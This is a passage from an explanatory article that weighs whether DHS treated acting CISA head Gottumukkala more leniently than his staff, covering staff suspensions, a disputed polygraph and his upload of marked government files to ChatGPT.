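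- **The dates may be a coincidence.** Nothing published connects the suspensions to the uploads, and the first suspension letters went out at the very start of the week in which the alerts reportedly came.

The suspensions came from Boyajian, who worked at DHS headquarters, so they were not simply Gottumukkala punishing his own staff. But the Democrats claim that Gottumukkala directed a newly created unit to investigate the suspended staff when he should have left the matter to the inspectors general. If so, he was involved in an inquiry into people who could say whether he had failed a test.

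The polygraph dispute offers a fairer comparison. According to the letter, when someone fails such a test, CISA's chief security officer must alert the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and start a review of that person's clearance. The Democrats could not establish whether anyone had done this for Gottumukkala. If nobody did, then staff lost their clearances over an accusation while he kept his after failing two tests, in the same department and over the same events. That would be much better evidence of a double standard than anything to do with ChatGPT, but it depends on his having failed, which he disputes.

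New India Abroad, citing Politico, reported that an employee was suspended for two months after a camera caught them making an obscene gesture at Gottumukkala's empty Tesla Cybertruck. An agency can punish rudeness, but two months is a long suspension for that, and it is hard to justify when sending marked government files to an outside company has led to no publicly known penalty.

To show that DHS went easy on Gottumukkala over the uploads, we would want to know how it treated ordinary employees who did the same thing. Such employees may exist, if Reuters' sources were right that suspected misuse by staff led to the May 2025 ban on commercial chatbots. If DHS disciplined any of them, their cases would be the ones to compare with his.
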